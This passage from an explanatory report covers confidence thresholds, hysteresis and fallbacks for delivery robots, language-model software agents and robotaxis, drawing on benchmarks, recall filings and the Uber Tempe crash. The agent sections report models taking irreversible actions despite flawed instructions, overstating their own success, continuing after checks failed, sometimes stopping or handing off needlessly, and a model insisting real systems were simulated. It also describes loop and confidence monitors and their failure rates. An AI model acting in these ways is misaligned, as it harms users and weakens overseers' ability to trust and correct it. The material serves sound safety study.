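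The remedy in the last column is hysteresis, which means using a stricter limit for leaving cautious mode than for entering it. The robot slows down when the radius rises above 1 m and returns to normal only when it falls below 0.8 m. *SOTER* also sets a stricter condition for returning to normal, using a smaller set of "safer" states inside the safe ones. According to *Safety Control Synthesis with Input Limits* (2018), the gap between the two limits indirectly determines how often a system switches.

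The gap has to be larger than ordinary fluctuations. If the robot could return to normal below 0.95 m, it would need only 15 hits in a row after a miss at 0.99 m. At a miss rate of 10%, about one miss in five is followed by such a run. With the limit at 0.8 m, the robot needs 33 hits in a row, which follow only about 3% of misses.

Requiring a minimum time in cautious mode also protects against lucky runs. *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes the trade-off: the system switches too often if the minimum time is too short and responds slowly if it is too long. The 2025 parcel robot had to stay with its simple controller for 12.45 seconds, the longest that controller had taken to get back to the path in simulation. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covered about 6 m in that time, most of one side of the 7.5 by 10 m track. The backup kept the robot within its limit, but the long stays removed all the speed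 gained from the learned controller. With that controller fully trained, the robot averaged 0.49 m/s on this track, the same as with the simple controller alone.

The 2026 robot instead returned control as soon as it was close enough to its path and heading in nearly the right direction. In three runs on a real urban track, its longest intervention in the analysed part of the route lasted about one second. The two robots had different controllers and tracks, so the return rule alone doesn't explain the difference. But a fixed stay in backup slows the robot needlessly after a false alarm. In another test, a jump in the planned path triggered the backup for a single control period, or 0.05 seconds. With the earlier rule, that false alarm would have slowed the robot for more than 12 seconds.

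A third option is to wait until the danger has been absent for a set time. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) lets a learned controller resume only after the risk has stayed acceptable for T seconds. The delivery robot, for example, could speed up again once the radius has stayed below 0.8 m for two seconds. It would then recover quickly from a short disturbance but stay slow for as long as misses kept recurring.

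Only cautious mode should have a minimum duration. A robot that had to stay at normal speed for two seconds would keep driving towards a sliding pedestrian. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) rejects imposing a minimum duration on every mode because this would break the controller's safety guarantee. Instead, it mixes some of the safe controller's action into normal operation so that the robot reaches its limits less often.

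The robot should also speed up gradually. Predictions that were accurate at 1.1 m/s may be worse at 2.1 m/s, because people react differently to a faster robot and the robot needs to predict further ahead to be able to stop. If it raises its speed by 0.1 m/s each second, the increase takes ten seconds, during which it observes about a hundred outcomes. If the radius rises above 1 m during that time, the robot slows down immediately.

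Speeding up a recovery too soon can take a robot too far off its path, as happened with the 2026 parcel robot. It had two backup controllers, one that could recover from more situations and one that usually recovered faster. With a half-second look-ahead, each controller kept the real robot within 1 m of its path when used alone. When the robot could switch between them, it exceeded that limit three times, by up to 11 cm. Jäger and colleagues traced the violations to switching directly to the faster controller during a recovery.

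## Applying the method to software agents

A software agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, programs such as a web search, a database query or a file editor. Every tool call involves a prediction. When the agent runs a query, it predicts roughly what will come back, and when it edits a file, it predicts that the program will still work afterwards. The delivery robot usually learns the outcome after one second, whereas a software agent may learn it immediately, much later or never.

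| Prediction | Outcome | When it arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A query will return about 200 rows | The number of rows | At once |
| An edit will leave a file in a certain state | The file, read again | At once |
| The changed program will pass its tests | The test results | After seconds or hours |
| The change does what the user wanted | The user's verdict | After days, if at all |
| Nobody needs the deleted records | A complaint | After months or never |
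| An action the agent decided against would have failed | None | Never |

The agent has to record its prediction before it makes the call. Once a query has returned 140 rows, a language model can easily produce a reason why 140 is right.

### A migration with 60 rows missing

Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database table. The old table has 200 rows, so the agent predicts 200 in the new one, but it counts 140. It was going to delete the old table next. The 60 missing rows may be duplicates that the new table rejected, or customers that the copying script lost.

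The agent can delete the old table anyway, ask a person, or first run a read-only query that counts the distinct customers in the old table. Suppose a wrong deletion carries a penalty of 1,000, a question 10 and the query 1. If there is a 30% chance that the script lost customers, deleting at once has an expected penalty of 300.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the query finds exactly 140 different customers, and that deleting would then be wrong 0.5% of the time, for an expected loss of 5. In that case the agent deletes. If the query finds any other number, the agent asks, for a loss of 10. The expected loss from checking first is therefore 1 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.5, compared with 10 for asking straight away.

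Whatever the query finds, the original prediction was wrong, so the agent should be less confident about other tables it copies with the same script and check each one before deleting anything. If the next tables match their predictions, it can gradually return to checking less.

### Reversibility sets the threshold

If the agent renames the old table instead of deleting it, a mistake might take a minute to undo and cost only 5. The expected cost of going ahead is then 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the agent shouldn't bother anyone with a question. Its confidence is the same as before, but the action is now reversible. With a question still costing 10, the cost rule gives very different thresholds for different actions:

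| Action | Cost of an error | Confidence needed to act without asking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read some rows | Almost 0 | None |
| Edit a file that has a saved earlier version | 20 | 0.50 |
| Send an email to a customer | 200 | 0.95 |
| Delete the only copy of a table | 1,000 | 0.99 |

Language models do not reliably make this distinction by themselves. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a flaw, such as contradictory instructions, that should have made the agent refuse or ask. The models correctly handled 58.5% of the flawed tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of those that only called for a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

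The threshold therefore belongs in the software that runs the tool calls. Liu and colleagues sort tools into those that only read, those that verify and those that change something. The software could use the same labels to allow read-only calls freely and hold any irreversible call until a check succeeds.

### A separate record for each kind of action

An agent might send a thousand good chat replies and make twelve correct deletions. The chat replies are almost no evidence of how reliably it deletes, and twelve successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22% (at 95% confidence). To support a threshold of 0.99, the agent would need about 300 deletions without a mistake.

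Different tools can push an agent's confidence in opposite directions. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how confident a small language model was in its wrong answers. Training it to use web search raised that confidence from 0.88 to 0.95 on one set of factual questions, while training it to run code lowered it from 0.97 to 0.87 on competition mathematics. They attribute the difference to the tools' feedback, since search results are noisy and code gives a definite result. A tool's effect also depends on the subject. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of agents that forecast events, web search helped with economics and sport but often made no difference or did harm in politics and science.

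*Dynamic Confidence Bands per Action Type* (Assuncao, 2026) describes a system that gives each kind of action two confidence thresholds. The agent acts on its own if its confidence is above the upper threshold. A person reviews the action in full if confidence is below the lower one, and the action gets a quick check if confidence is in between. Both thresholds rise when recent actions of that kind have failed and fall when they have succeeded. The abstract reports no test results, but the design is useful because a person who reviews a held email also gives a verdict on it, so the agent still gets the evidence it needs to recover when its thresholds are high.

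### Confidence over many steps

A software agent can have high confidence in each step of a long task but low confidence in the task as a whole. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of no errors is 61%. In real runs, errors are often linked because a wrong result at one step becomes the input to the next.

Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, a paper from the student workshop of the computational linguistics conference ACL, proposes a way to carry doubt forward. The method sorts tool results into categories such as success, partial result, error and empty. The confidence at step t is

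cₜ = δ × rₜ + (1 − δ) × cₜ₋₁ × g,

where rₜ is the model's raw confidence in its current reasoning, cₜ₋₁ is the confidence at the previous step, and δ is the weight of the current step. When each result falls into a single category, g is the probability that the model had given to the category that actually arrived.

Suppose rₜ and cₜ₋₁ are both 0.9, δ is 0.4, and the model gave a full result a probability of 90% and a partial one 8%. Confidence is then 0.85 if all 200 rows arrive and 0.40 if only 140 do. With these settings, confidence would sink to 0.78 even if every step went as expected, so the formula needs calibrating before anyone compares its output with a threshold. Mao has tested the underlying confidence method only on reasoning problems without tools, and the version for agents is still a plan.

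The same paper shows why a run's average confidence can mislead. Confidence averaged 0.93 in one successful run and 0.88 in one failed run, which also looks healthy. But in the failed run, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.61 at the fourth step before recovering. A rule that flags any drop of more than 0.25 would have caught this, though two runs are too few to show how often such a rule works.

A larger test gives reason for doubt. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 coding tasks and had each estimate its own agent's chance of success. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates after seeing the finished work averaged 73%, but its agent had succeeded on 35% of the tasks.

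Its average estimate fell from 67% a quarter of the way through a run to 47% at three quarters. This improved calibration but did not better separate successful runs from failed ones, because confidence fell about equally in both. At both points, a successful run got a higher estimate than a failed one only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs cut the share of failed solutions it rated at least 70% likely to be right from 72% to 45% across the three models. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell equally for good and bad solutions, so a simple recalibration would have done at least as well. These models are no longer current, and confidence can be much better at ranking attempts by their chance of success. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, nearly all the attempts in which Gemini 3.5 Flash had least confidence were failures. An operator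 has to test the ranking on the model and tasks in question.

### Agents that find the evidence and carry on

Lower confidence is only useful if it changes what the agent does. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 recent models with industrial data analyses. At certain points, a check could show that the next analysis would be meaningless, for example because a measuring instrument was too imprecise. The study compared the models' decisions at the same points with data that passed the check and data that failed it. The models made the right choice 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% when they should have stopped or changed course. In 174 of the wrong decisions, the model had already recorded the correct result of the failed check.

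This scoring is strict because running a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the final report omits it. Experts who read a sample of reports from 11 of the models estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where the agent should have stopped or changed course.

Peng and colleagues then told the models that a justified stop counted as finishing the task. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% in the 52 cases where it should have stopped or changed course, but fell from 82% to 67% in the 248 cases where it should have continued. It gained about 29 correct decisions in the first group and lost about 37 in the second. The permission was therefore worthwhile only if wrongly continuing does at least 1.3 times as much harm as wrongly stopping or changing course. Twelve of the 13 models still stopped correctly less than half the time.

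Permission to stop can also lead an agent to stop without regard to the evidence. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a small model with this permission often stopped too early. When an information source would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of the questions before receiving any real result.

In one study, coding agents were less likely to persist with tasks they couldn't complete alone when they had a specific way to ask for help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models repair tasks with an obstacle, such as a folder the agent had no right to change. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agents gathered enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the limit of 80 steps. Adding a tool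 for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that reached the limit to 6.7%.

The tool also sometimes made the agent too cautious. In ten runs, the agent handed over a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. About a quarter of the handover messages lacked information the person needed, usually about what the agent had already done or tested.

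TechRadar, citing Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that in everyday use Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and asked about twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones. These figures don't measure whether it asked at the right moments.

### A monitor that watches for loops

A monitor can also use an agent's actions instead of its stated confidence. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduce each step of a run to a label such as "search" or "edit" and count loops, in which the agent returns to something it has already done. In their coding data, failed runs contained about twice as many loops as successful ones. Their monitor raises an alarm when the rate of looping passes a limit.

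At a strict limit, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser limit, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. However, 84.3% of these runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have been correct nearly as often and would have caught every failure. Out of 100 runs, about 16 succeed, and the monitor at the looser limit would flag about 11 of those, so stopping the agent at each alarm would lose most of its successful work.

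The strict limit is therefore the better choice for stopping runs automatically. Its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%, because the test included only about 63 successful runs. The looser limit could alert a person, who would have to look at about 83 of every 100 runs.

The limits also don't transfer to other tasks. On two other collections of tasks, a version of the monitor with an extra rule flagged far too many runs, and only 31% and 16% of its alarms were correct. On one set of web tasks, successful runs looped more than failed ones, so an alarm for looping would have flagged the wrong runs.

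### When the agent judges its own outcomes

An agent that interprets its own results can explain away the evidence against its predictions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined security tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had given them access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real.

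Anthropic then showed each tool result to fresh copies of the same model, without the history of the run. The copies were much more likely to take the results as evidence that the system was real. A monitor that relied on the original model's reasoning would have missed the problem, because that model had concluded that its surroundings were simulated.

Where possible, a program should compare the outcome with the stored prediction, for example by checking a predicted row count against the actual count in the database. Where only a language model can judge, a fresh copy of the model should be given the prediction and the tool result but not the agent's explanation. The copy may still share the agent's weaknesses, so a person should review a random sample of its judgments.

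### Which guarantees carry over

The long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal inference holds for outcomes that a program can check, because its proof makes no assumptions about where the outcomes come from. If an agent predicts ranges for row counts with a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, its number of misses will never exceed 10% of its predictions by more than three. When the range becomes unlimited, the agent no longer has a useful prediction and should run a check or ask.

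The same guarantee helps little with rare actions. Over twelve deletions, it would allow four wrong ones. It also weakens when outcomes arrive late. If customers report missing records only after the agent has made a thousand more predictions, all of those predictions could miss before the agent makes its first correction. When the agent judges its own outcomes, the guarantee covers only the miss rate the agent reports. Methods for partial feedback can help when outcomes are missing, but they still need some true outcomes.

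Split conformal prediction requires new errors to be of the same kind as the recorded ones. Tasks from many similar users may nearly meet this condition, but successive steps of one run do not. A new version of the model can also violate it, so the operator should recalibrate after every upgrade. The false-alarm limit of a sequential test depends on the same condition unless the agent counts only one outcome per task, which delays alarms.

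Guarantees that rely on a safe fallback carry over to software agents only if the agent can stop safely. An agent that stops halfway through a migration may leave new orders in one table and old ones in another. Many databases offer transactions, which apply a group of changes together or not at all. Inside a transaction, the agent can stop at any point before the final confirmation and leave the old table unchanged, so it should count the rows just before it confirms.

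## Too much caution and too much trust in driverless cars

A driverless car that stops may be blocking an intersection, whereas a software agent inside a database transaction can usually stop without affecting anyone else. Waymo, which runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States, has had trouble with both too much caution and too much trust. During a power cut in December 2025, some of its cars waited so long at intersections that they held up traffic. In 2026, others drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed.

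### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car asks a remote helper to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

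According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed around noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual number, and Waymo suspended its ride service 55 minutes later. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it doesn't show how many were due to dark signals.

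*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because the cars still had to get off the streets. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the outage.

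Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment. After the blackout, it began giving the cars information about regional outages so they would cross dark intersections more decisively. It also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which could help it respond sooner to the next outage.

### When every car asks at once

Most unfamiliar situations affect one car at a time, but a blackout affects hundreds at once. Suppose a fleet normally sends 40 requests for help a minute and its helpers can answer 80. If the requests are independent, the number per minute has a standard deviation of about 6 (the square root of 40). The number will almost never reach 80, so the helpers appear to have plenty of spare capacity.

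Suppose a blackout raises requests to 200 a minute. The helpers can answer only 80 a minute, so the queue grows by 120 a minute and reaches 1,200 cars after ten minutes. A new request then waits 15 minutes. Even if the power comes back at that moment and requests fall to 40 a minute, the helpers need another 30 minutes to clear the queue.

The longer a car has to wait for help, the lower its confidence threshold for crossing without help should be. Suppose a wrong decision to cross does 100 units of harm and each minute of waiting does 1. When helpers answer within half a minute, waiting does at most 0.5 units of harm, so the car should cross without help only if its confidence that crossing is safe is at least 99.5%. When the wait is 15 minutes, waiting does 15 units of harm and the threshold falls to 85%. A car with 95% confidence should request help on a normal day but cross without it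 during the blackout. The car can't work out which threshold to use from its own sensors, because they don't show how long the queue for help is.

Lowering the threshold automatically whenever the queue is long would be risky. After an earthquake, the helpers would be busy and the roads might be damaged, so the cars' confidence could be wrong. Philip Koopman, an engineer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, called the blackout a warning shot for that reason. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argues that companies need backup helpers for such failures.

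Sending fewer requests is safer if the cars have good information about the cause. In the invented example, outage information must eliminate at least 60% of requests to keep the queue from growing. If it eliminates half, 100 requests a minute still arrive, and after ten minutes the wait is two and a half minutes. A car could also clear the intersection and park before sending a request, which would make a long wait much less harmful.

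The order in which helpers answer requests also matters. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers might have had to move one car before they could free another. Smith also speculates that poor handling of the queue made the delays worse than the shortage of helpers alone would have.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also get stuck without asking anyone for help. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which the robot's predictions of where people will walk are so uncertain that it finds no safe path and stops.

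Suppose two people are walking towards the delivery robot, 3 m apart, and the robot needs a gap of 0.8 m to pass between them. The circle around each person has a radius of 0.3 m plus 0.4 m for every second of prediction. One second ahead, the circles leave a gap of 1.6 m. Two seconds ahead, they leave exactly 0.8 m, and three seconds ahead they touch. If the robot would reach the two people in three seconds, it finds no path and stops, although both would have walked past safely.

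Smaller circles would solve this example, but Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of each person are not enough in general. In a dense crowd, there may be no gap even with perfect predictions of where everyone would walk if the robot weren't there. People get through because others make room for them. Trautman and Krause therefore predicted the movements of the robot and the people jointly, with each adjusting to the others. This reduces excess caution but creates a new risk of too much trust, because the robot now relies on people to step aside.

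A four-way stop depends on the same kind of cooperation, because a driver who never edges forward may never get a turn. But Waymo attributed its delays during the blackout to waiting for helpers, so those delays are not clear evidence of this problem.

### Sudden stops and traffic cones

A car that brakes hard for a false alarm can be hit from behind. Suppose a robotaxi and a following car are both travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 15 m apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the robotaxi also brakes at 6 m/s², it stops after 19 m. The car behind needs 41 m to stop but has only 34 m, so it hits the robotaxi. If the robotaxi brakes at 3 m/s², it stops after 37.5 m, which gives the car behind 52.5 m, enough to stop in time.

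In December 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating robotaxis made by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, after three were hit from behind when they braked hard. Cruise recalled its cars in 2024 to correct the braking. Hively (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* that passengers of other companies' robotaxis have also experienced sudden stops. These cases show that hard braking can be dangerous, but not how often it injures people or prevents a worse crash.

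People can also trigger a car's caution on purpose. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A cone costs almost nothing and can hold up the car, its passengers and the traffic behind it. Making the cars less cautious about all cones would make them more likely to enter closed lanes, so the software has to distinguish a cone that moves with the car from one that stands on the road.

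### Moving off in front of a school bus

A feature meant to keep cars from getting in the way can make them move when they should wait. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, since children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), explains why. The software had a feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no such trouble until a new release in August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars then sometimes calculated that they were in the bus's way and moved to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

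Waymo finished updating all 3,067 cars by 17 November, but the violations didn't stop. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

This case is relevant to the change Waymo made after the blackout. Cars that cross dark intersections more decisively cause less congestion, but Waymo also has to check that they still wait when a police officer is directing traffic or a pedestrian is crossing.

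### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures began in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, when one Waymo car drove past a ramp-closure sign into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. These dates come from the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

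CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that passenger Elliot Slade's car drove through a construction zone that month. Slade said that it sped up despite construction signs and police lights. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential area.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 cars. New software recognized construction zones better and gave them more weight than before relative to other freeway hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

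The problem returned in the autumn. The next recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

On 6 November, another Waymo tried to pass a police traffic break in San Francisco. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, one or more police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on so nobody can overtake. This creates a gap in the traffic so crews can remove debris or clear an accident. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

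On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in other states too. On 19 November, it filed a recall covering 4,488 cars. As of 30 November, it had no software fix, so it was keeping the cars off freeways.

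A second recall, filed the same day, concerned officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had already updated the software by 6 November.

### What the filings establish about the causes

The filings don't establish that the cars were too confident that the lanes were open. The recall report of 2 July attributes the construction-zone incidents to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards, to a failure to recognise the zone, or to both. It doesn't divide the incidents between these explanations or give any confidence figures, and the form's field for the cause is blank.

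The two faults need different remedies. Suppose a car can either enter a lane that may be closed or stay behind another hazard, and staying carries a penalty of 50. If its software assigns a penalty of only 20 to entering a closed lane, the car will enter even when the predicted chance of a closure is 100%. Lowering the software's confidence in its predictions can't correct that. If the penalty for entering a closed lane is 1,000, the car should stay out whenever the chance of a closure is above 5%.

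If the software failed to recognise the zone, over-confidence is a more plausible explanation. The car may have given a high probability to an open lane, in which case lower confidence could have made it slow down. Or its predictions may not have included a closure at all. Then there was no probability to adjust, and the car needed another signal, such as a published list of closures or a warning from a car that had just passed the cones.

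Less is known about the traffic break, because the DMV's statement describes what the car did but not why. The software may not have recognised the manoeuvre, or it may have recognised the police cars and treated them as slow vehicles to overtake.

Floods are a clearer case of a car responding too weakly to a warning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers a recall that followed flooding incidents in spring 2026. The defect was that a car could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Because the car could already detect the hazard, a more sensitive detector would not have been enough.

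### The Tempe crash

The best-documented case of over-trust is much older. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had predicted. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives this sequence:

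| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the adjacent lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the adjacent lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the adjacent lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

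Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary, and it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane once the label had stayed the same for a moment. As a result, it never predicted that the woman would walk across the road, although the sensors tracked her doing so for more than five seconds.

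The software had enough time to stop the car. At 45 mph, the car covered about 20 m each second, so it was about 50 m away when the software first labelled her a bicycle. The car could have stopped in about 42 m within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

The software detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It was designed to then delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would still prevent the collision, so it did not brake hard to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

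The human backup also failed. According to the NTSB's final report, the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The investigators criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and for putting one person in the car instead of two.

The software repeatedly predicted that the pedestrian would stay still or move along the lane, but each time she moved sideways. A monitor could have added up these errors and slowed the car, but only if it had kept the record when the pedestrian's label changed. The NTSB did not test such a monitor, so its effect is uncertain. The software discarded her tracking history with each new label, so earlier errors did not affect later predictions. The frequent label changes were also a warning, because they showed that the software could not classify her consistently. After the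 crash, Uber changed the software to take the tracking history into account and to brake even when it could only reduce the impact.

### How often cars crash overall

These failures are exceptions in a good overall record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Rivers cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the L.A. Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

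A driverless car can have a good average safety record and still be dangerous in rare conditions. Suppose one mile in 10,000 has a closed lane, and on those miles the car is 100 times as likely to injure someone as a human driver is on an ordinary mile. If it has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers everywhere else, its overall rate is 0.18 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0.19 of the human rate. That is still 81% fewer injury crashes, so the overall figure would hardly reveal the problem. Crash rates also leave out delays, such as the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late.

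### Why one threshold cannot prevent both failures

In most of these cases, there was a signal that could have changed the car's behaviour:

| Case | Available signal | Missing response | Uncertainty about the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackout | Surge in requests across the fleet | Clearing intersections without waiting for a helper | How many of the long stops were due to dark signals |
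| School buses | Flashing lights and stop arm | Staying stopped | Why violations continued after the update |
| Closed freeway lanes | Closure signs and cones | Staying out of the lane | Whether recognition or priorities failed in each incident |
| Traffic break | Police cars weaving across the lanes | Staying behind them | Whether the software recognised the manoeuvre |
| Flooded roads | The car's own detection of water | Stopping instead of only slowing | How confident the software was that the road was passable |
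| Tempe | Sideways movement and changing labels | Braking earlier | Whether a record of errors would have triggered braking in time |

If a fleet used a single confidence threshold, raising it would make the cars wait longer at dark traffic signals, and lowering it would send more of them into closed lanes. Suppose a car at a dark signal is 95% sure that it can go. If an error would do 100 units of harm and waiting for a helper would do 15, the car needs to be only 85% sure, so it should go. Later, the same car is 97% sure that a lane between some cones is open. If an error there would do 1,000 units of harm and staying out would do 5, the car needs to be 99.5% sure, so it should stay out.

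No single threshold lets the car cross the intersection and keeps it out of the lane. At 0.95 or below, the car crosses the intersection but enters the lane. Above 0.97, it stays out of the lane but waits at the intersection. At 0.96, it makes both mistakes. Like the delivery robot's different actions, the two situations need separate thresholds, and each car must be able to detect which situation it is in.

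Setting separate thresholds doesn't settle how a car should respond, which can range from leaving a wider margin to stopping completely. A car should stop behind a school bus but not in the middle of a dark intersection. During the blackout, the operator also needed to make a decision for the whole fleet, because only it could see that hundreds of cars were sending the same query.

Waymo's June update responded this way by making a car slow down if it might be in a construction zone. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite the earlier corrective actions. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents such incidents but makes trips slower when the freeways are clear. The DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, so Waymo will have to test them in those situations.

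## Testing the whole loop before and during deployment

An operator has to test the predictions, threshold, alarm and response together. Testing a detector alone would not give California the evidence it wants from Waymo, whose cars could detect a flooded lane and still not stop for it. The delivery robot's engineers can test the whole loop in four stages. They inject shifts in simulation or on a closed course, replay recorded runs, run the new software in the background on real streets, and finally let it drive.

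### Injecting shifts

The engineers need to know exactly when each shift starts to calculate how long the robot took to detect it. Tsai and Hariri describe every fault they inject by its type, trigger, duration, severity and expected harm, and the engineers can describe each shift the same way.

To test a sudden shift, the engineers can lay a sheet of artificial ice on the closed course. To test a gradual one, they can turn the camera by a tenth of a degree a day. A patch of ice that takes eight seconds to cross tests whether the robot speeds up again afterwards. Combining ice with a turned camera tests whether one fault hides the other. The engineers also need ordinary runs and runs with harmless novelty, such as carnival costumes, to count false alarms. Some shifts should come after a long calm period, because such a period can shrink the circles and delay some alarms.

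Every version of the software should face the same shifts. Tsai and Hariri tested six versions of their simulated car with the same traffic, routes and faults, running each version 108 times. One version's monitor checked only whether the car was already breaking a mission rule. Its detection rate of 41% would have made it look useful in a test that measured only detection. But the car used its fallback about 30 times per run and completed 44% of its missions, the same as the car with no monitor.

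### What to measure

Six measures cover both over-caution and over-trust:

- **Miss rate after a shift:** the share of outcomes outside the circle in the first ten seconds.
- **Detection delay:** the time from the start of the shift until the alarm goes off or the robot slows down.
- **False alarms:** the share of encounters with an alarm although the predictions were good enough to act on.
- **Time in fallback:** the share of each run that the robot spends slowed down or stopped.
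- **Time to recover:** the time from the end of the shift until the robot is back at normal speed.
- **Total cost:** 50 for each error plus 1 for each pause.

The short window matters because a good hourly average can hide a dangerous minute. In this invented example, two robots each make 36,000 predictions in an hour with a target miss rate of 10%:

| Part of the hour | Predictions | Misses by robot A | Misses by robot B |
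| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 minutes on dry pavement | 24,000 | 2,370 (9.9%) | 2,280 (9.5%) |
| 1 minute on ice | 600 | 120 (20%) | 420 (70%) |
| 19 minutes on dry pavement | 11,400 | 1,110 (9.7%) | 900 (7.9%) |
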